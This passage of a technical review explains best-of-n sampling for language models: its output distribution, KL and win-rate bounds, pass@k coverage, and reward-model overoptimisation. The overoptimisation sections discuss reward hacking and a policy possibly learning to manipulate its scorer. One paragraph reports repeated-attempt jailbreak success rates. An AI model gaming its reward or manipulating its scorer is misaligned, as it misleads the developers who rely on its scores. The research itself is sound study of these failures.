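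Cui and Ye used 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Probability usually started spread across the options and then gathered on one. In 32% of instances the model backtracked, meaning that one option led for at least three repetitions in a row before another took over and stayed ahead to the end. For example, when asked what starfish are, the model first favoured "fish" and then "echinoderm". The abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question in 72% of cases, compared with 25% by chance, according to Cui and Ye. The probabilities took 54% more repetitions to settle when the wrong answers were plausible than when they were absurd.

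Cui and Ye describe the model's backtracking between answer options as a structured search. Accuracy was 34% higher in instances with backtracking, and they infer that backtracking improves accuracy. The correlation doesn't establish this, since the model may backtrack more often on questions it can answer. Only 52% of switches ended on the correct option. The prompt also supplied all four options, so the model did not have to generate any.

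Slow accumulation of evidence could produce the same curves without any step that scores the options against each other. A quick association would first favour "fish", and later repetitions would add weight to the right answer. Cui and Ye read the hidden states but did not alter them. Edits like those Bush and colleagues made in Sokoban would be a better test, because they could show whether changing the leading option partway through also changes the final answer.

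## What does best-of-n sampling do to a model's answers?

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest direct optimiser that a developer can put on top of a language model. A chess engine builds a tree of possible continuations around its network, whereas best-of-n only compares finished answers:

1. Draw *n* answers to the prompt, independently, from the base policy.
2. Score each one with a reward model or another verifier, which is anything that checks candidate answers, such as a set of unit tests or a proof checker.
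3. Return the answer with the highest score.

Best-of-n sampling needs no access to the model's weights. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can therefore use it on a model it reaches only through another company's interface.

The samples are independent, so a high score early on does not improve the later draws. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, tried a search that shifts each new batch towards whatever scored well in the last one. It raised the reward faster per sample than best-of-n did.

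### The distribution of the winner

Drawing *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest score is itself a policy, because it gives each possible answer a probability of being returned. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derived that probability for the case where no two answers have the same score.

Let *F*(*y*) be the probability that one draw from the base policy scores at most as high as answer *y*, and let *F*⁻(*y*) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The draws are independent, so all *n* score at most as high as *y* with probability *F*(*y*)ⁿ, and all *n* score strictly lower with probability *F*⁻(*y*)ⁿ. The winner is *y* when the first of these happens and the second doesn't, which gives

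$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

For example, a model might have three possible answers with base probabilities, from worst to best, of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The values of *F* are then 0.3, 0.9 and 1. With *n* = 4, the probability of returning the worst answer falls from 0.3 to 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008, that of the middle answer rises from 0.6 to 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.648, and that of the best answer rises from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.344.

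Only the ranking of the answers matters here. A reward model that doubled all its scores would produce the same winners. Dividing the new probability of *y* by the old one, *F*(*y*) − *F*⁻(*y*), leaves a sum of *n* terms, none of them larger than 1:

$$\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi_1(y)} = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} F(y)^{\,n-1-j}\,F^-(y)^{\,j} \;\le\; n$$

Best-of-n makes an answer at most *n* times as likely as it is in a single sample. An answer near the top of the ranking becomes almost *n* times as likely. If each answer is very unlikely, an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely with *n* = 16, since 16 × 0.5¹⁵ is about 0.0005.

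### How far the answers move

The KL divergence from the base policy measures the total shift. When every individual answer is very unlikely, as with long texts, the rank *u* = *F*(*y*) of a random answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner's rank has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du \;=\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Researchers had used this formula for years as though it were exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound.

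They also bounded the win rate, how often the best-of-n answer outscores a fresh answer from the base policy, counting a draw as half a win. If we draw *n* + 1 answers and give *n* of them to best-of-n and one to the base policy, each answer is equally likely to score highest, so the win rate for best-of-n is *n*/(*n* + 1), or less if there are ties. The same reasoning explains the toy model that Jones proposed for Hex, in which a player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time.

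| *n* | KL divergence, at most | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 66.7% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 99.9% |

Best-of-n sampling selects an answer by its score, and the win rate is calculated with that same score, so a high win rate means better answers only if the score tracks the true reward.

Both bounds can be far from the true values. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad answer only if all *n* samples are bad, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. As *n* grows, the policy approaches one that always gives the good answer, and its divergence from the base policy rises towards a limit of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula, however, gives 5.91 nats at *n* = 1,000 and keeps growing. The win rate levels off at 75%, because the base policy also gives the good answer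 half the time, and the resulting tie counts as half a win.

The formula fails when the same answer appears repeatedly among the samples. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ, which is negligible for 16 samples of an essay. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was far off once *n* reached about 20. Studies that used it to compare best-of-n with other methods therefore overstated how far best-of-n had drifted from the original model, which made it look slightly worse than it was.

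### The reward-tilted policy

How good is best-of-n compared with the best possible policy? The answer depends on how much drift from the base policy is acceptable. A common way to set the trade-off is to look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

where *r* is the reward and β is the price of each nat of drift. The solution is the reward-tilted policy:

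$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

It multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The constant *Z* rescales the results to add up to 1. Lowering β moves the policy further from the base, until nearly all the probability is on the answers with the highest rewards.

In the two-answer model with rewards of 0 and 1, best-of-3 gives the good answer with probability 1 − 1/8 = 87.5%, or odds of 7 to 1. The tilted policy gives it with odds of exp(1/β) to 1, so the two policies are the same when β is about 0.51.

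Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains the model's weights to approximate the tilted policy. Sampling directly from the tilted policy is rarely possible, because its normalising constant *Z* is a sum over every answer the model could write. Best-of-n avoids computing *Z* because it uses only samples from the model and their scores.

When individual answers are very unlikely, best-of-n multiplies the probability of each answer by *nF*(*y*)ⁿ⁻¹, where *F*(*y*) is the answer's rank. This equals *n* exp((*n* − 1) ln *F*(*y*)), so best-of-n is itself a tilted policy, with reward ln *F*(*y*) and β = 1/(*n* − 1). The two methods therefore give exactly the same policy when the real reward is a constant multiple of ln *F*(*y*), plus a constant. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that this is the only such case for a single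 draw from a continuous range of answers.

For other rewards the match is approximate, but can be close. In the earlier model with three answers, the reward of each answer can be set to its chance of beating a random base answer (0.15, 0.6 and 0.95). Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.445 nats and a win rate of 71.7%. The tilted policy with the same divergence gives the answers probabilities of about 0.04, 0.55 and 0.41. These differ noticeably from those of best-of-4, but the tilted policy's win rate is only slightly higher, at 72.4%.

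Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, explained why best-of-n and the tilted policy should converge for long answers. If the KL divergence from the original model must not exceed Δ nats, setting *n* = exp(Δ) keeps best-of-n within the limit, because its divergence is at most ln *n*. They showed that its expected reward then approaches the best achievable within that limit as the answers get longer. They also proved that any policy within the limit with nearly optimal reward must be close to the tilted policy in KL divergence, so best-of-n must be too.

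The proof assumes that each token is independent of the ones before it and that the reward is a sum over tokens, neither of which holds for real language models. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relaxed the first assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones. Their result concerns the divergence per token, so the total difference between the two policies may still grow with length. The required number of samples also grows exponentially with length. For example, a divergence of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens totals 10 nats, which requires about 22,000 samples. The theorem offers an explanation for why best-of-n has often matched or beaten reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence in experiments, but it does not guarantee this result for any particular model.

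### Soft, blockwise and threshold versions

Soft best-of-n draws *n* answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(*r*/β). With β = 1, three answers that score 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The method becomes ordinary best-of-n as β shrinks to zero, and approaches the tilted policy as *n* grows with β fixed. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) proved in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that soft best-of-n never diverges from the base policy more than the tilted policy does, whatever the value of *n*. A developer can therefore cap the drift by choosing β, whereas ordinary best-of-n may keep drifting as *n* rises.

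Blockwise best-of-n samples n candidates for each block of tokens, keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from it. Beirami and colleagues report that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with about a tenth as many samples. It needs fewer samples because the divergences of successive blocks add up. An answer written in five blocks, with four candidates for each, takes as much generation as four whole answers, but its divergence can reach 5 × 0.636 = 3.18 nats, about the limit for best-of-64. A drawback is that the scorer has to judge unfinished answers.

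A third version keeps drawing until an answer's score reaches a set threshold. If one answer in 16 passes, the method takes 16 draws on average and has a win rate of 96.9%, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16. But it drifts further, by 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. Beirami and colleagues conclude that a threshold gets more reward for the same amount of computation, while best-of-n gets more for the same amount of drift.

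### Coverage with a perfect verifier

For many tasks an answer is simply right or wrong, and a perfect verifier can tell which. Best-of-n then succeeds whenever at least one sample is right. If each sample succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Drawing more samples helps only if each one has a nonzero probability *p* of success. With *p* = 0.01, at least one of 100 independent samples succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of 300 succeeds 95% of the time. The second sample adds 0.99 percentage points to the chance of at least one success, and the 101st adds 0.37.

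Averaged over a benchmark, this chance is called coverage, or pass@k when *k* is the number of samples. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing a larger number *N* of samples for each problem, counting the correct ones, *c*, and working out how often a random subset of *k* would contain at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If 2 samples out of 10 are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

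Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Language Monkeys* that models could solve many more problems when sampled repeatedly. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with unit tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one sample and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000.

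Sampling a weak model repeatedly was sometimes cheaper than sampling a strong one once. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while a single attempt solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With total computation held equal, Llama-3-8B had better coverage than the 70B version on two sets of mathematics problems and one of formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always the better choice for competitive programming.

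All eight Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Their true chance of success was probably not zero, because a language model sampled in the normal way gives every possible text some probability. But 10,000 failures on a problem make a success rate above about 1 in 3,300 unlikely, and the true rate could be many orders of magnitude lower.

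The mathematics results need more caution than those for code and proofs. Coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, but the check compared only the final answer with the answer key, so some of those successes may be lucky guesses. A user without the key also would not get the benefit, since accuracy stayed near 41% when a majority vote or a reward model selected the answer.

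### Why whole benchmarks improve slowly

Applying the single-problem formula to a model's average success rate overstates the benefit of repeated sampling, because problems vary in difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reused the MATH samples from Brown and colleagues and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per sample. If all the problems were equally hard, ten samples would include at least one correct answer for 1 − 0.73¹⁰ = 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching models gives limited help, since different models tend to struggle with the same problems. Success rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80 between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B.

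An extreme case from *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows where the error comes from. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its coverage is 50% at any number of samples. Putting the average success rate of ½ into the formula gives 75% for two samples.

Brown and colleagues found that average coverage *C* usually follows the pattern −ln *C* ≈ *ak*⁻ᵇ, where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. When coverage is high, −ln *C* is roughly the share of problems still unsolved, so that share falls as a power of *k*. This was puzzling, because the chance that all *k* samples fail on any individual problem, (1 − *p*)ᵏ, falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed both patterns in the same data and explained how both can hold.

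Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of problems unsolved after *k* samples is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

so 9 samples leave 10% unsolved and 99 samples leave 1%. If every problem had a success rate of ½, which is the same average, 9 samples would leave only 0.2%. In the first case, sampling quickly deals with the easy problems, and after *k* samples most of those that remain have success rates below about 1/*k*. Progress from then on depends on how many very hard problems there are.

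Schaeffer and colleagues proved that coverage follows a power law with exponent *b* when, and under mild conditions only when, the density of problems with success rate *p* behaves like *p*ᵇ⁻¹ close to zero. A smaller *b* means more very hard problems and slower progress. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) states that halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/*b*) times as many samples, which is twice as many for *b* = 1 and about ten times as many for *b* = 0.3. If the model has no chance of solving some problems, coverage levels off below 100%.

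The power law disappears when there are no very hard cases. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries many variations of a harmful request until the model complies. The attacks' success rate followed a power law for most of the models, but rose faster for Llama 3 8B, which complied with all 159 prompts within the allowed number of attempts.

Forecasting coverage at large *k* from a small experiment is risky for the same reason. A hundred samples per problem can't reliably distinguish a success rate of one in ten thousand from one in a million, although 10,000 more samples would probably solve a problem with the first rate and not one with the second. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that *n* samples per problem only partly determine pass@k for any *k* above *n*, even with an unlimited number of problems. Forecasts beyond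 that point depend on an assumption about how success rates are distributed near zero.

### Repeated sampling with agents in 2026

Repeated sampling still helps much stronger systems. In *Verifiable pXRD*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol a crystal's chemical composition and simulated X-ray diffraction pattern, and asked for the arrangement of its atoms. On 20 problems, single attempts succeeded 68.8% of the time on average, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 90% of the problems. All eight attempts failed on the other two problems, whereas eight attempts would have solved nearly all the problems if they had been equally hard.

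This task has an unusually good verifier. A program can calculate the diffraction pattern that a proposed structure would produce and measure how well it fits the observed one. In all 18 cases where at least one candidate was correct, choosing the best-fitting candidate gave a correct answer. The sample is small, and a good fit doesn't rule out another structure that fits equally well.

The same measure worked much less well as a threshold. On the full set of 200 problems, a cutoff that accepted only 1 of 59 wrong structures also rejected 72 of 141 correct ones. Best-of-n avoids this difficulty because it only has to rank the candidates for a single problem. But a threshold can save computation, since easy problems don't need eight attempts. When Chen and colleagues had a language model review each solution and order another attempt only if it looked wrong, the agents solved 18 of 20 problems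 with at most two further attempts on each.

### The logarithm of the cost

Multiplying the number of samples by ten adds at most about 2.3 nats of divergence, whether *n* goes from 10 to 100 or from 100,000 to a million. The compute needed to generate the samples grows in proportion to *n*, while the resulting optimisation grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

The same relationship holds with a perfect verifier. If the base policy answers correctly with probability *p*, finding one correct answer takes 1/*p* samples on average. A policy that gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base policy, has a divergence of ln(1/*p*) from it. For *p* = 0.01, that is 100 samples and 4.6 nats, and for *p* = 0.000001, a million samples and 13.8 nats. *DecompRL* (2026) uses ln(1/*p*) to measure how difficult a problem is for a given model.

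Rewards can grow even more slowly as samples are added. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 samples is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, and the best of a million is 4.9 above. If training improves the base policy so that a rare correct answer becomes ten times as likely, finding it takes about a tenth as many samples on every later query of that kind.

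## What goes wrong when the score is imperfect?

When a score is imperfect, drawing more samples can make the expected answer worse, which never happens with a perfect score. Best-of-n selects for mistakes in the score as well as for quality, and beyond some number of samples the true reward may fall while the proxy reward keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking. Policies trained on a faulty score show the same pattern, so neither direct nor amortised optimisation avoids the problem.

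In a 2022 experiment, for example, a small reward model scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, "A sponge" scored highest. Out of 100, the highest-scoring answer was a description of a tornado. The top score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the true reward for the top-scoring answer fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and with 30,000 samples the top-scoring answer was a pothole, which had a true reward of 0.55. The decline in true reward becomes regular only when averaged over many questions.

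### An experiment with a model in place of people

The puzzle comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive because each measurement needs many judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.

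They then optimised a GPT-3-type language model against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n, with *n* up to 60,000. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm that updates the weights in small steps. In both cases the true reward rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, they found that the gain in true reward followed

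$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The positive constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, before they ran the experiment with 60,000 samples, so its fit to the later results was a prediction. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

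Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), with a gain of *a*²/(4*b*). For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* − *b* ln *d*, so the peak is at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), with a gain of *b* exp(*a*/*b* − 1).

On a best-of-n curve with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, or 4 nats. Solving ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* = 4 puts the peak at about 150 samples. The gain is 0.83 with 10 samples, 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000, which is about the gain from four or five samples. Using several times more samples than the peak therefore lowers the gain only slightly on this curve, but the gain keeps falling as *n* increases. The formula reaches zero gain at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples.

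Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so the true reward declined less under optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher true reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

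The experiment treated the gold model as correct by definition, so it leaves out the errors of human judges, who sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want. The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, which may have made their errors more alike than those of a proxy and a person.

### Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

As KL divergence from the original policy increases, reinforcement learning raises the true reward and overoptimises much more slowly than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues argue that this comparison is misleading because divergence grows differently in the two methods. Best-of-n always samples from the original policy, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Each reinforcement learning update starts from the policy the last one produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of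 the number of steps.

Some of that movement is unrelated to the score. If training shifts a model from American to British spelling, and spelling affects neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, the divergence rises but both rewards stay the same. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little divergence. KL divergence is still useful for comparing two runs of the same method, but a given number of nats does not represent the same amount of optimisation in best-of-n as in reinforcement learning.

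The proxy reward is a better basis for comparison, since both methods try to increase it. The two curves look much more alike when plotted against it. Reinforcement learning at first gains less true reward for the same rise in proxy reward, but later reaches a higher peak than best-of-n. In this experiment, therefore, the amortised method was no more vulnerable to the faulty score than the direct one, even though it moved much further from the base policy.

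Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a policy's weights to fit people's choices between pairs of answers. Despite the name, this is amortised optimisation; "direct" means that it skips the reward model. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, varied the amount of divergence allowed, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

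The win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With a loose limit on divergence, the models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once. The formula for reinforcement learning and a quadratic in *d*, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, both fitted these win rates well, so the data do not distinguish between them. The decline remained after a correction for the models' longer summaries.

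### Why the true reward falls

The simplest cause is noise. Suppose the proxy is the true reward *X* plus an independent error *Z*, and both follow bell curves with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score *s*, the average true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward. The best of 1,000 answers by proxy score is then 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in true reward, compared with 3.2 if the score were exact. Its proxy score is 4.6 on the same scale, so a developer who trusted the proxy would expect twice the actual improvement. The true reward still rises with every extra sample, so noise of this kind cannot explain a fall in true reward.

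Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's errors on extreme answers unlike those it learned from. Among ordinary answers, for example, longer ones might always be better. A proxy that learned to reward length would then work well on ordinary answers but badly on the very long ones that hard optimisation finds. Length may also be only a side effect of something else, such as how informative an answer is, in which case selecting for length adds words without adding information.

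Even errors that are independent of quality can undo the gains if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *z* is 1/*z*². The largest of *n* errors is then typically around √*n*, or about 10 among 100 answers and 100 among 10,000. If quality follows a bell curve, the best true quality rises only from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. With enough samples, the highest-scoring answer is nearly always the one with the largest error, and its expected quality falls back towards that of a random answer.

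Independent errors in the score cannot make the expected quality of the chosen answer worse than that of a random one. That can happen only if high scores go with unusually bad answers, as they would if a policy learned to manipulate its scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

### Is best-of-n a poor use of samples?

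Since 2025, theorists have disagreed about whether overoptimisation makes best-of-n a bad method or only means that *n* must be chosen sensibly. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the reward model is accurate on typical answers from the base policy, with mean squared error ε² on those answers.

Since best-of-*n* makes any answer at most *n* times as likely, the mean squared error on the winning answers can be as high as *n*ε², and the typical error as high as ε√*n*. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest score, and every other score is exact. Then ε is only 0.01. Best-of-100 returns a worthless answer about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time.

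Too few samples are also a problem, because they may not include a good answer. Let *C* measure how poorly the base policy covers the good answers. If answers are simply right or wrong and the base policy is right with probability *p*, then *C* is 1/*p*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

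With *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, this bound is smallest at about 160 samples, where it is 0.19. At 10,000 samples it is 1, the entire range of the reward. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss grows like ε√*n*, so a tighter proof could not remove the second term in general.

No method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee a shortfall much below ε√*C*, which is about 0.03 in this example. Best-of-n cannot always get that close, even with the ideal *n*, because *n* is its only setting, and raising it to find better answers also increases exposure to scoring errors.

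Huang and colleagues' alternative, called inference-time pessimism, separates the two jobs. It gives each answer a weight of

$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where *r̂* is the proxy reward and β sets the degree of caution. The program draws a batch of answers and chooses the cutoff λ so that the average weight is 1. It then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. With three equally likely answers that score 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and β = 0.4, the cutoff is 0.2. The weights are 0, 1 and 2, so the best-scoring answer is returned two-thirds of the time.

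The weights limit how much more likely any answer can become, however many samples the program draws. The guarantee therefore does not get worse as *n* grows, and with the right β it matches the best possible shortfall up to a constant factor. The reward-tilted policy uses exponential weights and lacks this protection. On some problems, no setting of the KL penalty achieves the same guarantee.

The advantage was smaller in experiments. With Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6%, while pessimism left it roughly unchanged. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best value of β for each case but kept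 *n* at 8,192 for best-of-n.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion by using a different measure of success. People usually evaluate chat models by comparing pairs of answers, as they do to train reward models. Sriraman and Block therefore measured success by the win rate under the true reward, and the reward model's error by the share of pairs of typical answers that it ranks in the wrong order.

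Measured by win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* is as good as any method that samples and scores, up to a logarithmic factor. The examples that made it look inefficient relied on rare answers with large errors in their reward. Such errors can change the average reward a lot, but they affect win rate less because a lost comparison counts the same whatever the margin. Sriraman and Block also showed that inference-time pessimism can do far worse on win rate than the best method.

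The two sets of theorems are consistent, and both show that best-of-n is vulnerable to reward hacking at large *n*. Which set to use depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. Win rate is a reasonable measure for a writing assistant, where a worse reply is only disappointing, however much worse it is. It suits medical advice less well, because it counts a dangerous answer and a clumsy one as the same loss.

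A developer can't use either theory to choose *n*, because the bounds depend on errors that are unknown in practice. The bounds also describe the worst case. The bound for win rate contains the misordered share of pairs multiplied by *n*, so if a reward model misorders one pair in ten, the bound is no longer useful by *n* = 10, even though best-of-10 may work well.

### How much search the data can support

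A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more search. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much more, using a simple model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A dataset holds *M* comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen before anyone knows which prompt will come up, and a fraction *p* of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. No policy within *K* nats of the base policy can then gain more than

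$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The formula combines a limit from the data with a limit from the divergence budget. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so they can at most be used to identify the best of those 2*pM*, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 ln(2*pM*)) above the mean. With a divergence budget of *K* nats, a policy can gain at most σ√(2*K*), however good the information. Aouad and colleagues also constructed datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the combined limit.

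They conclude that the budget *K* should be close to ln(*pM*). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one optimises further than the data can support. For best-of-n at large *n*, the divergence is about ln *n* − 1, so the number of samples worth drawing grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. But increasing both raises the attainable gain very slowly. If *p* stays the same and *pM* rises from a thousand to a million, the gain increases by only about 40%.

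To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true reward, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-*n* reached at any *n*.

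For the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for ln *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. When the labels were noisy, ln *M* fitted slightly better than √(ln *M*). For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(ln *M*) fitted significantly better. The experiments strongly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but are weaker evidence for the exact formula.

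The advice about *K* is harder to apply. The fraction *p* is a stylised measure of how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, and it cannot be read directly from a real dataset. The theory therefore shows how the budget should change as data accumulate, but the starting budget has to be found by experiment. The theory also predicts only that gains level off, because the proxy in the proof gives unfamiliar answers an average score. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed requires a proxy that scores some unfamiliar answers too highly.

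### Remedies

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the obvious remedy of penalising a trained policy for diverging from its starting point had only the same effect as stopping training early. For a given distance moved, the true reward was the same whatever the size of the penalty. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes looks more promising, because the reward model is then trained on the answers the policy currently gives. If *k* reward models, each trained on new data, guide equal parts of the distance *d*, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional true reward of *bd* ln *k*. This assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same across rounds. Retraining reduces the loss from tail errors (the *b* term) but not the loss from ordinary noise.

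Sriraman and Block propose changing best-of-n so that it returns a random answer from a fixed top fraction of the samples, rather than the highest-scoring one. With 1,000 samples and a fraction of 1%, it picks one of the ten highest-scoring answers. With 100,000 samples, it picks from the top 1,000, so extra computation makes the cutoff more precise without making the selection more extreme. They proved that this keeps the guarantee of well-tuned best-of-n and does not get worse with more samples, but they did not test it on a language model, and someone still has to choose the fraction.

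The right amount of caution may vary from prompt to prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts it using the scores of the sampled answers. If high scores are rare, the method weights answers almost exponentially by score, as soft best-of-n does. If many answers score near the maximum (the paper's meaning of a heavy tail), favouring the top scores more strongly has little to gain and may mostly select scoring errors, so the weights rise only linearly, as in inference-time pessimism.

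Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 samples on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. As the number of samples grew, true reward under best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while under pessimism it levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than pessimism and avoided the decline seen under best-of-n. Its estimate of the tail can be unreliable with fewer than 50 samples, and it adds settings that need tuning.

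These methods all take the faulty score as given. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, try to improve the score by combining several models. They adjust each model's weight so that the combined score selects correct answers as often as possible on a small set of prompts whose answers they can check. A model that tends to score wrong answers higher can receive a negative weight. On visual science questions and grade-school mathematics, this calibration made the selection more robust to bad scorers while preserving performance.

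Combining models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In a simple case that Wang and colleagues analyse, *m* equally reliable models whose errors have correlation η are worth

$$\frac{m}{1+\eta(m-1)}$$

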